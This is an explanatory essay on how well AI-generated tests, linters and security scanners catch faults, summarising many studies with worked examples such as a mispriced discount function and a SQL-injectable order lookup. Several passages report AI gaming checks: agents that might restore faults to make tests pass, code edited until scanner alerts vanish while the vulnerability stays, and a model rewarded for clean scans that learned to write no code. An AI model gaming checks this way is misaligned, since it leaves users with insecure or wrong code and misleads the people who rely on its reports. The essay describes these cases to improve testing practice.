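Coverage and mutation scores are most useful for choosing a model or tool to generate regression tests. A team can give each candidate the same few hundred methods from code that has worked for a long time, then compare the average branch coverage per method. If the averages are close, the raw mutation score on a sample of the methods or the price may help the team choose.

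The study used only Java and one style of prompt, so the results may differ for Python or for an agent that can run its tests and revise them. The prompt also asked only for unit tests, not for high coverage. If a tool generates tests to raise coverage, its coverage may no longer predict detection well. Zhao and colleagues list this as an open question.

Replaying real faults is a better way to compare two test suites from the same model than comparing their coverage or mutation scores. If suite X detects 22 of 40 past faults and suite Y detects 17, with 7 detected only by X and 2 only by Y, then only those 9 faults help show which suite is better. If each of the 9 were equally likely to be detected by either suite, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time. X is therefore probably better, but we would need more faults to be confident.

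Replaying also gives an estimate of the detection rate, which a correlation can't. Of ten suites, the one with the highest mutation score may still miss half of the real faults, and a mutation score of 75% doesn't mean that the suite detects 75% of them. A team needs the detection rate to work out how likely code is to be faulty after it passes.

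## Tests that an AI writes from code that is already wrong

Coverage and mutation scores both rest on the assumption that the current code is correct. An agent that writes a function and then its tests often makes the same assumption, because the code is the most detailed description it has of the function. If the function is wrong, the tests may then pass on the faulty behavior and fail once it is fixed.

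### How a fault gets into the expected values

Suppose the requirement was that members who spend 100 or more get 10% off. A model misread this as 10 off and wrote the version of `price` used so far. A model then reads that function and writes Suite C:

```
assert price(150, True) == 140     # should be 135
assert price(50, False) == 50
assert price(100, True) == 90      # right under both readings
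assert price(150, False) == 150
```

All four assertions pass, and the suite kills all six mutants. But a member who spends 150 should pay 135, so the first assertion checks for the wrong price. If someone later corrects the function, that assertion will fail, and an agent told to make the tests pass might put the fault back.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains that older test generators, such as EvoSuite and Randoop, are designed to assert whatever the code does now, on the assumption that it is correct. It is harder to know what a language model's tests are based on, because the function's name, a comment or similar code in the training data may suggest the correct behaviour even when the code being tested does something else.

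The same paper notes that people usually judge generated tests by whether they pass and cover the changed code, which rewards wrong expectations such as the 140 here.

A real example is fault Lang-14 in Defects4J, which affects `StringUtils.equals`, a method that should compare the text of two objects whatever their type. The string `"abc"` and a `StringBuilder` (an editable text buffer) that contains "abc" should therefore count as equal. The faulty version calls `cs1.equals(cs2)`. For a Java string, that call returns true only if the other object is also a string, so the method wrongly returns false for this pair.

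Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, showed a model faulty code, and it wrote a test that expected two values to be unequal. When they replaced the code with a short description that a model had written from the same faulty code, the new test expected the values to be equal and exposed the fault.

### How often models copy the fault

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen call a test *misguided* if it passes on the faulty version of the code and fails on the fixed one, and *effective* if it does the opposite. An earlier study greatly exaggerated the problem by counting every test that passed on faulty code as misguided. About 94% of those tests also pass on the fixed code, because most inputs do not trigger the fault.

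This study used the same 318 Java methods and 13 model settings as the coverage study by Zhao and colleagues. Each setting produced about 3,500 tests from the faulty methods and about as many from the fixed ones. Of the tests written from faulty code, 3.84% were misguided and 2.98% were effective. Of those written from fixed code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% were effective.

These shares look small because most tests give the same result on both versions. Among the tests that gave different results, 57% of those written from faulty code expected the faulty behaviour, compared with 5% of those written from fixed code. On average, a model that saw the faulty code wrote at least one effective test for 45 of the 318 methods (14%), and at least one misguided test for 62. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* cites a similar result for single-function benchmarks,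 where writing tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

To see whether the code itself was steering the models, Zhao and colleagues measured how likely a model was to produce a given test *T* after reading code *C*. The score is the average log probability of the test's tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates one at a time:

$$S(T, C) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i=1}^{|T|} \log P(t_i \mid C, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

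With DeepSeek-V3 as the scoring model, misguided tests had an average log-probability per token of −1.31 after the fixed code and −1.21 after the faulty code. Each token was therefore about 10% more likely after the faulty code, and the effect compounds over a whole test. Effective tests were less likely after the faulty code, averaging −1.30 compared with −1.23 after the fixed code. Two other scoring models showed the same pattern, and no model scored tests written by a model from the same developer.

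Better models may not solve this problem. Reasoning models wrote a larger share of effective tests than the other models when they saw fixed code (8.99% against 7.96%), but also a larger share of misguided tests when they saw faulty code (4.61% against 2.94%). Across the 13 settings, the two shares had a correlation of 0.72. A model that follows code accurately will also write tests that follow the code's mistakes. With so few settings, though, this is only a tendency among 2025 models and may not hold for others.

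Giving the model more attempts also added more misguided tests than effective ones. When a test failed to execute, the researchers sent the error message back and asked the model to revise its tests. After three rounds with the faulty code in the prompt, each setting had gained an average of about 18 effective tests and 32 misguided ones. This result is worrying because coding agents work in a similar loop.

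### Good inputs with wrong expected values

A model can choose an input that triggers a fault and still write an assertion that passes. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured these two steps separately, using faults that models had made.

Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four public benchmarks. Half came from task descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete. The study's researchers compared each program with the benchmark's own solution and found 73,785 faulty ones. They dropped the faults that more than a quarter of the tests triggered, then kept the hardest one for each task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

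A test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program and the benchmark's solution give different results for the test's input. It *detects* the fault only if its assertion also rejects the faulty result. The researchers drew test suites from a pool of model-written tests, adding tests until each suite matched the pool's statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. On average, these suites triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. The researchers had selected hard faults, which helps explain why so many were never triggered, but not why so few of the triggered ones were detected.

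The researchers then tried to repair the assertions. They took tests that triggered a fault, kept the inputs, and had a model write the expected result from the task description without seeing the code. The model got up to five more attempts if the test crashed. Among suites chosen by mutation score, the best result was for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use many libraries, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, detection was still below 14% after the repair.

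These percentages include faults that the suite never triggered, which no assertion could have caught. A fairer measure of the new assertions is the share of triggered faults they caught, which was 36% to 48% on MBPP, the benchmark of short Python problems, and 10% to 37% on BigCodeBench. The model therefore missed more than half of the triggered faults, even with a revealing input and a description.

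For suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, detection did not change in any of the 20 combinations, which is hard to explain. The paper attributes this to the repair changing only the assertions and not the inputs. But that is equally true of the suites chosen by mutation score, and detection depends on the assertions. The unchanged figures are therefore weak evidence that better assertions don't help suites chosen by coverage.

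### Two studies with better results for AI

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) compares tests written by Claude with human-written tests from Django, a web framework, and Pandas, a data analysis library. Claude's tests came from Extractor, a private tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks to analyse Apple programs. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had directly asked it to.

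Leith scored each test in four ways. He undid the code change that came with the test and checked whether the test failed. He mutated the lines in that change, then mutated the other code that the test ran. Finally, AI agents graded the test's design, and a person checked the flaws that the agents rated as critical.

| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the code change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
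| Mutants killed in the changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed in the code that the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Claude's and Django's results are close. On the first measure, Leith found with 95% confidence that Claude's rate was at most 3.3 percentage points below Django's. Tests by recent Claude models in two open-source projects, Quay and AWX, also scored broadly similarly on the two measures he applied to them. In Quay, 10.3% of a sample of tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% for later models. Current models may therefore write better tests than studies that used 2025 models suggest.

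*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-written tests detected far more faults than human-written ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for 29 past faults in open-source Python projects, and these tests detected 20 of the faults (69%). The projects' own general-purpose tests detected 5 (17.2%). Average line coverage was similar, at 88.5% for the model's tests and 84.8% for the human ones.

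### What the studies gave the models

Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at what information each model had and what the researchers counted as correct.

| Study | What the model had when it wrote the expected values | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The faulty method and its surroundings | The fixed version |
| Hamidi and colleagues, repaired tests | A revealing input and a task description, without the code | The benchmark's solution |
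| Leith | The project that it was developing | The code as committed |
| Vathana and colleagues | The function, the fix and a description of the fault | The fixed version |

Leith's methods start from the committed code and exclude any test that fails on it. If a test and the function are based on the same misunderstanding, the test passes and is kept. Suppose one commit added both the discount to `price` and Suite C. Undoing the code change makes `price(150, True)` return 150, so the assertion that expects 140 fails. This failure counts as a success for the test, although the correct price is 135. The two mutation measures have the same limitation.

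The design grading could catch some wrong expectations, because it checks whether an assertion matches the test's name and comments. But a model that writes an incorrect discount of 10 in the assertion will probably write 10 in the comment too. Leith's results are good evidence that Claude's tests protect existing behaviour about as well as those of two respected projects, but not evidence that the existing behaviour is right.

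The 96.6% figure overstates how well the tests protect even against later changes. If a commit adds a new function, undoing it removes the function, and any test that calls it will fail. Design grading found seven Extractor tests with weak assertions, and manual analysis confirmed that all seven were defective. Five of them had counted as successes when Leith undid the code change, three of those five because the change had introduced the code they tested.

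Many of the human-written tests sampled from Django and Pandas exist because a user reported wrong behaviour, so their expected values had a source outside the code. A second person also reviewed them. Extractor, the project with AI-written tests, had no outside users or independent reviewer. That makes its tests' high scores impressive, but it also means that a misunderstanding shared by the code and its tests could have gone unnoticed for longer.

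Vathana and colleagues gave their model material that included the fix, which shows both the faulty and the correct lines. Developers had written the human tests for a different purpose, before the fault was known or without it in mind, so those tests were almost certain to score low. The researchers say this is not a direct comparison of ability, which would require giving human testers the same information.

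Their result does support asking a model for a regression test during a bug fix, with the bug report and the code change in the prompt. But even with both, the model missed nine of the 29 faults, so developers still need to run each new test on the old code to confirm that it fails.

All four studies are consistent with the idea that models write useful tests when the code is right or when they have another source for the right answer, and do much worse when faulty code is their main source. This does not explain the size of every difference, because the studies also used different languages, models and faults. Leith's models are newer than those of Zhao and colleagues, but none of the four studies tested such recent Claude models on code known to be faulty, so we don't know whether these models copy faults less often than the 2025 models did.

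### Writing tests without seeing the code

The best-supported remedy is to replace the faulty code in the prompt with a description of the intended behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tried several versions of this. Every prompt also contained some context, such as the method's name and the fields of its class. In the table, "bug search" means the model first had to look for mistakes and missing steps in the code. The last column gives the average number of methods, out of 318, for which a test detected the fault.

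| Main content of the prompt | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Faulty code, with bug search | 3.85% | 3.06% | 54 |
| Faulty code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| No code or description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
| Description only, with bug search | 1.91% | 4.98% | 87 |

Adding a description or telling the model to look for bugs helped little while the faulty code was still visible. Models detected more faults when given neither code nor description than when given the faulty code. However, only 57% of the tests written without either passed on at least one of the two versions, compared with 81% of tests written from a description, which means many of them were guesses.

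The same model wrote each description from the faulty code, so the description could have repeated the mistake. The researchers checked all 636 descriptions that two of the models wrote after a bug search. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the fault in 15% of its descriptions and stated the correct behaviour in 62%. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 21% and 47%. The remaining descriptions did neither.

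In one example, a method inserted tooltip text into a web page without escaping it (neutralising characters that have a special meaning in HTML). The basic description stated that the text "should be properly escaped" before it reached the method, which made escaping the caller's job. The model then wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones. After a bug search, the description stated that the method itself escapes the text, and all five tests that gave different results on the faulty and correct versions were effective.

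These faults were in public libraries, where a method's name, such as `equals` or `generateToolTipFragment`, is a strong clue to what it should do. The name `price` doesn't suggest a 10% discount, so a description written from that function would almost certainly give the discount as 10 off, and the tests would be as wrong as before. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may lack the knowledge to infer what specialised or private code should do.

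When code may already be wrong, the description of what it should do has to come from the requirement. "Members who spend 100 or more get 10% off" is enough to write `price(150, True) == 135` before the function exists. A test with a total of 100 would not catch code that takes off a flat 10 instead of 10%, because both give 90. The person or model writing the tests should therefore choose inputs for which likely misreadings give different answers. Committing the tests before the agent starts on the code and preventing it from editing them also helps, although the agent can still fit its code to tests it can see.

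There is less direct evidence for this approach. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) asked models for expected results from business requirements alone. The models' answers matched the requirements more closely than they matched the system under test, as they should when the system is faulty. But the paper calls itself a pilot and its findings preliminary. The low detection rates that Hamidi and colleagues found after hiding the code suggest that a description often isn't enough to get the expected value right.

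### Using a separate model or context

A second model might not repeat the first one's misunderstanding, but misleading code in its prompt can still mislead it. In all 13 settings that Zhao and colleagues tried, faulty code led to more misguided tests than fixed code did. Their improvement came from changing the model's input rather than the model. A new session with the requirement and the function's signature, but without its body or the earlier conversation, is therefore a better choice than a different model that is given the code. Combining a different model with a clean context may help more, but none of these studies measured that.

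### Properties and metamorphic relations

Some tests don't need an exact expected value. A *property* is a rule that should hold for many inputs, such as that a member never pays more than a non-member. A *metamorphic relation* says how the result should change when the input changes. With a percentage discount, doubling a total of 100 or more should double what the member pays:

```
for total in [100, 150, 200]:
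    assert price(2 * total, True) == 2 * price(total, True)
```

A test that doubling a purchase doubles its price fails on the faulty function at the first total, because a purchase of 200 costs 190, while twice the price of a 100 purchase is 180. Nobody had to work out either price in advance. The property about members and non-members would pass, since both kinds of discount satisfy it.

A model can also derive a relation from faulty code. From the current version of `price`, it might reasonably conclude that once a member's total has reached 100, spending 50 more always means paying 50 more. The faulty code does behave this way, but the requirement doesn't allow it, so relations should come from the requirement too. None of the four studies measured how many faults relations catch, so the case for using them rests mainly on examples like this one.

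### Comparing with another implementation

A trusted implementation can supply the expected value for any input. Hamidi and colleagues used one to identify the faulty programs in the first place. When the benchmark's solution is the oracle, every fault that a test triggers counts as detected, so better assertions could not increase detection. The results depend on the trusted version being correct, since any mistake in it would cause correct programs to be labelled faulty.

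Most new features have no earlier version to compare against, so the method fits best when an agent rewrites existing code, for example to make it faster or to translate it into another language. The old and new programs can then run on the same inputs, and somebody can investigate any difference in their outputs.

If there is no trusted version of the code, one option is to have a model write several implementations and look for inputs on which they disagree. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 method that infers the intent of possibly faulty code and generates variants from that intent. The evidence that it can infer intent comes from only 40 fairly simple programs. The comparison would also miss the fault if every variant of `price` took 10 off, because they would all agree on the wrong answer.

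### Reviewing the expected values

Hamidi and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the assertions. This makes sense, because someone who knows the requirement has information that the code lacks. But none of the four studies tested how many wrong assertions reviewers find.

The review should be as easy as possible. For `price`, a reviewer could get this list instead of the test code:

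| Total | Member | Expected price |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Yes | 140 |
| 100 | Yes | 90 |
| 150 | No | 150 |
| 50 | No | 50 |

Anyone who knows that the discount is 10% can find the mistake in the first row without reading Python. The reviewer should work out a few answers before looking at the last column, because a plausible number is easy to accept. If there are hundreds of tests, the review can start with money, permissions and other results where a wrong value would do serious harm. If a model has written a description first, checking those few sentences may prevent many wrong assertions.

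People also need to decide what to do when a test written from a description fails. In the best-performing version of the description method, only about one in five tests that ran and failed on the faulty code had found the known fault. The rest also failed on the fixed version, so their expectations were wrong. An agent that resolves these failures by itself will usually be right to change the test, but it will sometimes delete the only evidence of the fault. Before it changes an expected value, it should have to quote the part of the requirement that supports the new value.

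## Linters and security scanners on AI-generated code

Linters, type checkers and most security scanners analyze code without running it, so nobody has to work out an expected result. They check the code against rules, each describing a pattern that is usually wrong. A clean report means that no rule matched, so its value depends on which faults the rules cover.

### Pattern rules and data flow

This function has a vulnerability called SQL injection. A visitor can put database commands in the web address, and the function will run them:

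```
def show_order(request, db):
    order_id = request.args["id"]
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = {order_id}")
```

The simplest scanners look for patterns. Bandit turns a Python file into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure, and runs a series of small checks on it. Semgrep uses rules written much like the code they match. A rule for SQL injection might match any call to `execute` whose argument is a string with a variable inserted. That rule would raise a false alarm if the inserted value were a constant that no visitor could change. It could miss the fault if the program built the query in one function and ran it in another.

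CodeQL can follow the data instead, a method called *taint tracking*. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) explains how it works. The analysis starts at a *source* of untrusted data, such as a field in a web request. It follows the data through assignments, function calls and string operations, and raises an alert if the data reaches a *sink*, an operation that is dangerous with untrusted data. It stops at a *sanitizer*, code that makes the data safe. In `show_order`, the source is `request.args["id"]` and the sink is `db.execute`. A constant in place of the source would cause no alert, and splitting the code into two functions would not normally hide the flow.

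Data often passes through libraries that the scanner does not analyse, so CodeQL relies on hand-written models of how each library function passes data from its inputs to its outputs. If a function has no model, the tracking stops there, even though the data still reaches the sink when the program runs. Stopping there keeps the analysis fast and limits false alarms, but as a result every taint tracker misses some real flows.

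### Faults without a pattern

The standard repair for SQL injection is to pass the value separately from the command:

```
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", [order_id])
```

With the injection fixed, neither kind of rule reports a fault. But any visitor can still read any customer's order by changing the number in the web address, because the function doesn't check that the order belongs to the person requesting it. This fault is called missing authorization. A general rule can't require that check everywhere, because the same code would be correct for a public product catalogue. Whether the missing check is a fault depends on who is allowed to read the record, and the code doesn't specify that.

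Linters and scanners can't detect mistakes in business logic for a similar reason. If a `price` function subtracts 10 instead of 10%, the code is still ordinary arithmetic, with no dangerous operation for a rule to match. Other faults depend on the state of the running system. A function that builds a list as long as the user requests may be harmless behind a server that limits such requests, but may exhaust the memory of one that doesn't.

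In *RiskyPy* (2026), Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues generated 101 security-sensitive Python tasks and ran the scanners Bandit and Semgrep on a model's solutions. The tasks covered 18 of the 25 classes in a widely used list of dangerous software weaknesses. The scanners never reported missing authorization or cross-site request forgery, in which another website triggers a request in a logged-in user's browser. The researchers think this is because general rules cannot detect such faults in a standalone script.

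*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines 1,186 vulnerabilities in deployed applications that people built largely by prompting a model. The vulnerabilities were concentrated in broken access control, injection and authentication failures. Of these three categories, taint tracking is well suited only to injection.

### Testing a scanner with known flaws

Planting one violation shows that a rule is active. To test the scanner more thoroughly, a team can collect several violations of each important rule and pair each one with a safe version, like the two versions of `show_order`. The scanner should report the violation and pass the safe version. Without the safe versions, a scanner that flagged every database query would pass the test.

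A language model can write examples of vulnerable code, but someone has to check that they are vulnerable. For *PurpCode* (2025), Liu, Diwan and colleagues gave a model the documentation for security rules and weakness classes and asked it for code that broke the rules or contained the weaknesses. Amazon's CodeGuru scanner confirmed only 2,485 of the 19,284 samples (12.9%) as vulnerable. The rest may have been safe, or may have had faults that CodeGuru missed or had no rule for. CodeGuru had 131 documented detectors for Python, while the standard catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists 943 types of weakness.

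Liu and colleagues wanted training data, so it made sense to discard the unconfirmed examples. Doing the same to validate a scanner would be a serious mistake, because a scanner will always have a detection rate of 100% on a collection that contains only faults it has already reported.

The examples should also include variants with the same fault in differently written code, such as code that uses the project's own database functions. Cao and colleagues found that plausible maintenance changes could remove CodeQL's alert for 26.2% of 172 vulnerable data flows in JavaScript packages while leaving the vulnerability in place. An agent that edits code until the alert disappears might make such a change by accident. A test exploit that works on the old version but not on the new one is much better evidence of a fix than a clean scan.

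A scanner's log may help explain why it missed a known fault. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) examines 33 cases in which Semgrep reported nothing on C and C++ code, 14 of which were missed faults. In nine of the 14, the log contained a diagnostic, such as a rule that timed out or a file that Semgrep could only partly parse. In five, Semgrep scanned different files from the ones developers changed to fix the fault. The logged problem doesn't always cause the miss, since a time-out in one file can't explain a missed fault in another, but it does show that the scan was incomplete.

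### Deciding independently which code is insecure

Planted examples measure detection only for the faults that someone thought to plant. To measure it on the code that a model normally writes, we need a way to tell which programs are insecure without relying on the scanner. One way is to write a security test:

```
def test_order_of_another_customer():
    response = get("/order?id=2", user="alice")   # order 2 is Bob's
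    assert response.status == 403                 # access denied
```

This test fails on both versions of `show_order`. A working exploit is even stronger evidence, because it carries out the attack, but a failed exploit doesn't prove that the code is safe. Human reviewers can judge a wider range of faults, although they often disagree.

Scanners can also be tested against vulnerabilities that have been formally proven. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports 1,055 vulnerabilities in AI-generated code that a mathematical solver proved exploitable. In a comparison, six scanners combined flagged 7.6% of the generated programs and missed 97.8% of the proven vulnerabilities. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the code, so an error in the model could make a harmless line look exploitable. However, the researchers selected seven of the vulnerabilities and got six of them to cause memory corruption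 in the running program.

With any of these methods, it's important to check that the program also works. A server that doesn't start will withstand every attack.

### Detection rates on three benchmarks

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compared Bandit and Semgrep with independent judgments of security. They used three sets of Python tasks:

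- SecEvalPlus has 140 programming tasks, each with functional tests and security tests. Many of its weaknesses have no pattern that a rule could match.
- BaxBench asks for web servers, then runs functional tests and real exploits against them. The study used 84 of its tasks.
- RiskyPy, here in a version with 73 tasks, kept a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. A language model judged whether the programs worked and were secure.

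Three models wrote the programs: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer and much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The table includes only programs that worked. The last two columns are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Detection rate | Secure programs flagged | Insecure share of unflagged programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 87.5% |
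| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 81.1% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 347 | 62.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 61.5% |
| BaxBench, Qwen 14B | 12 | 66.7% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 67 | 61.2% | 41.5% | 30.8% | 57.1% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 166 | 41.0% | 32.4% | 35.7% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 53 | 56.6% | 80.0% | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 181 | 58.0% | 81.0% | 71.1% | 47.6% |
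| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 211 | 45.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 27.3% |

The first row covers 102 working programs, of which 89 (87.3%) were insecure. The scanners flagged six programs, five of them insecure. Of the 96 programs with a clean report, 84 (87.5%) were insecure, so a clean report was no evidence that a program was secure.

The precision in that row is five out of six, or 83%. Picking programs at random would have given a precision of about 87%, because that share of the whole sample was insecure. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of insecure code in the sample.

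On BaxBench, warnings were equally uninformative about whether DeepSeek's programs were exploitable. The scanners flagged 32.4% of the exploitable servers and 35.7% of the others. The most common warning was about accepting connections on every network address, a setting the tasks required so that the tests could reach the server.

The high detection rates on RiskyPy are partly due to how its tasks were chosen. The scanners also flagged between 70% and 86% of the secure programs. DeepSeek programs with a clean report were less likely to be insecure (27.3%, compared with 45.5% overall), but only 22 of the 211 programs received one.

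The RiskyPy figures also depend on a model judge that is hard to validate. Two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 33. One considered 30 of the programs secure, and the other 17. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. On the 33 programs where the engineers agreed with each other, it matched them about 85% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would make flagged and unflagged programs look more alike than they are, so the warnings may be somewhat more informative than the table suggests.

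BaxBench and SecEvalPlus avoid this problem by running the code, although their tests can also miss vulnerabilities. The two larger models attempted every task three times, so their programs are not independent samples. The study used general rule sets without tuning and did not test CodeQL, so its numbers do not apply to every scanner. Still, the detection rate of the same tools ranged from 4% to 94% depending on the faults in the sample.

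### Similar totals for different programs

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 1,080 Python samples from GPT-4o. The model had written ten solutions to each of 108 tasks and had criticised and revised its own code. One reviewer labelled every sample and a second labelled one per task, with very high agreement between them.

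Semgrep passed 60% of the samples, close to the 61% that the reviewers considered secure, because its missed faults and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Its detection rate was 54% and its precision 52%, which works out to about 194 missed faults and 210 false alarms. CodeQL passed 80% of the samples, with a detection rate of 34% and a precision of 67%.

These figures imply that Semgrep was right about 63% of the samples and CodeQL about 68%. The paper instead reports agreement of 65% and 61%, which is inconsistent with its detection rates and precision.

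Clean reports were more useful here than on SecEvalPlus. Overall, 39% of the samples were vulnerable, compared with about 30% of those that Semgrep passed and 32% of those that CodeQL passed. Each label covers only the weakness that the task was designed to provoke, so a sample labelled secure may contain a different weakness.

One fault that neither tool reported was in a web redirect. The model had added a check meant to allow only addresses on a trusted site, but some outside addresses could still get through. A scanner may detect that a check exists without being able to determine whether it works.

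CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026). The researchers inspected 40 outputs, balanced between ones that CodeQL had flagged and ones that it had passed, and found only two missed faults and one false alarm. The sample was small, and 12 of the 41 rules had been written for the benchmark's scenarios. The results suggest that a scanner can be quite reliable for a known kind of fault if somebody writes a rule for it.

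### Exploits against code that passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) took 1,355 Python files from three security datasets and kept the 654 on which neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported anything. A small language model identified 394 possible vulnerabilities in 235 of these files, then wrote exploits and ran them in isolated containers. A vulnerability counted as confirmed if at least three of five attempts succeeded.

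The exploits confirmed 120 vulnerabilities in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed. Counting partial successes raises the total to 95 files, or 14.5%. The largest group of confirmed vulnerabilities (27) let an attacker use excessive memory or computing time. Across all 1,355 files, the scanners never reported some kinds of weakness, including weak random-number generators (15 confirmed cases), password hashes that are too fast to compute (9) and missing authorization (6).

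A range of 12% to 15% is therefore a reasonable summary of this experiment, but not an estimate for ordinary AI-written code. RedCode, a dataset of risky code for testing agents, supplied 88% of the confirmed cases. In SecurityEval, a set of hand-made programming tasks, the exploits confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected vulnerabilities. None of the files came from a coding assistant working on a real project.

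Errors were also more likely to go unnoticed because the same model suggested and confirmed the vulnerabilities, and no person checked the results. All 15 suspected weak random-number generators counted as confirmed, although the exploit often had to show only that the generator was not designed for security. But the exploits probably missed some real vulnerabilities, because they could test only what the model suggested and ran in containers without network access.

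The scanners checked all 1,355 files in 77 seconds. The model took almost 29 hours and used 96 million tokens, so this kind of testing is more practical for a few important parts of a program than for every change.

Running the code can also change how AI-written and human-written code compare. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), static analysis flagged AI-written and human-written C++ at similar rates. Sanitizers, which check a running program for errors such as invalid memory access, reported problems at a rate 3.6 times higher in the AI-written code. A formal verifier flagged slightly more of the human-written programs. The methods' findings overlapped little, so passing one check is weak evidence that code would pass the others.

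### Fewer warnings without more security

Lunghi and colleagues also tested several ways of having a model act on a scanner's warnings. In Steering, Semgrep checks the code after each new line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. A second method puts the alert in a comment in the code. A third, called FDSP, scans the finished program with either Bandit or Semgrep and has the model try several repairs.

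This table gives the results for DeepSeek on RiskyPy, as shares of all tasks:

| Method | Works | Works with no warnings | Works and judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| Alert in a comment | 81.3% | 22.4% | 45.7% |
| Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 53.9% | 66.2% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| Model reviews its own code, no scanner | 89.5% | 26.5% | 63.5% |

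Across the three models, these four scanner-guided methods gave 12 comparisons with unguided code. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only two, Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both with DeepSeek. Self-review without a scanner achieved nearly the same gain for that model. (A fifth guided method, PromSec, did not increase the share of working programs without warnings for any model on RiskyPy.)

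With only 73 tasks, the study could have missed small improvements. But for the two Qwen models, the change in judged security ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.5, so there is little sign of a benefit for a larger study to confirm.

Many warnings were false alarms. Between 39% and 52% of the flagged programs that worked were secure according to the judge, so clearing their warnings could not improve their security. Other programs stayed insecure after their warnings were cleared, either because the change hid the fault or because the program had another fault.

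Some programs lost their warnings because they stopped working. On BaxBench, the prompt told the models to ignore a recommendation if it conflicted with the task, but they still removed the required network setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had raised an alert and the unguided program worked. For DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of servers that the exploits could attack from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because some servers could no longer be reached at all. The share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted the exploits fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

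Chenail-Larcher and colleagues got a similar result when they had two small models repair code that Bandit had flagged. The share of programs without Bandit findings rose from under 10% to more than 50%, while the share that worked fell by almost half. Liu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a model with a reward for code without security findings. The model learned to write no code, which always counted as secure, so the researchers changed the reward to require some code.

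In the Lunghi study, how much a warning helped depended heavily on the kind of repair it required. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one is a small, local change, and the warning about the parser did more good than harm for two of the three models. Removing `eval`, which runs text as code, can require restructuring a program. With the `eval` warning, DeepSeek solved far more cases than it broke, while both Qwen models broke more than they solved. It therefore makes sense to give agents mainly warnings with a clear local repair, and to filter out warnings that contradict the requirements.

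### Linters, type checkers and ordinary bugs

Many linter rules concern how code is written rather than what it does. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (2026) sorts the rules of five Python tools into categories and finds that nearly half concern best practice. Other rules detect real faults. Pylint, for example, reports `except ValueError or TypeError`, which appears to handle both errors but handles only the first.

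Studies that count linter findings as defects can therefore be misleading. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) classifies too many nested blocks and excessive complexity as flaws in algorithms. A function can break both rules and still always give the right answer, while `price` breaks neither even when its discount is wrong.

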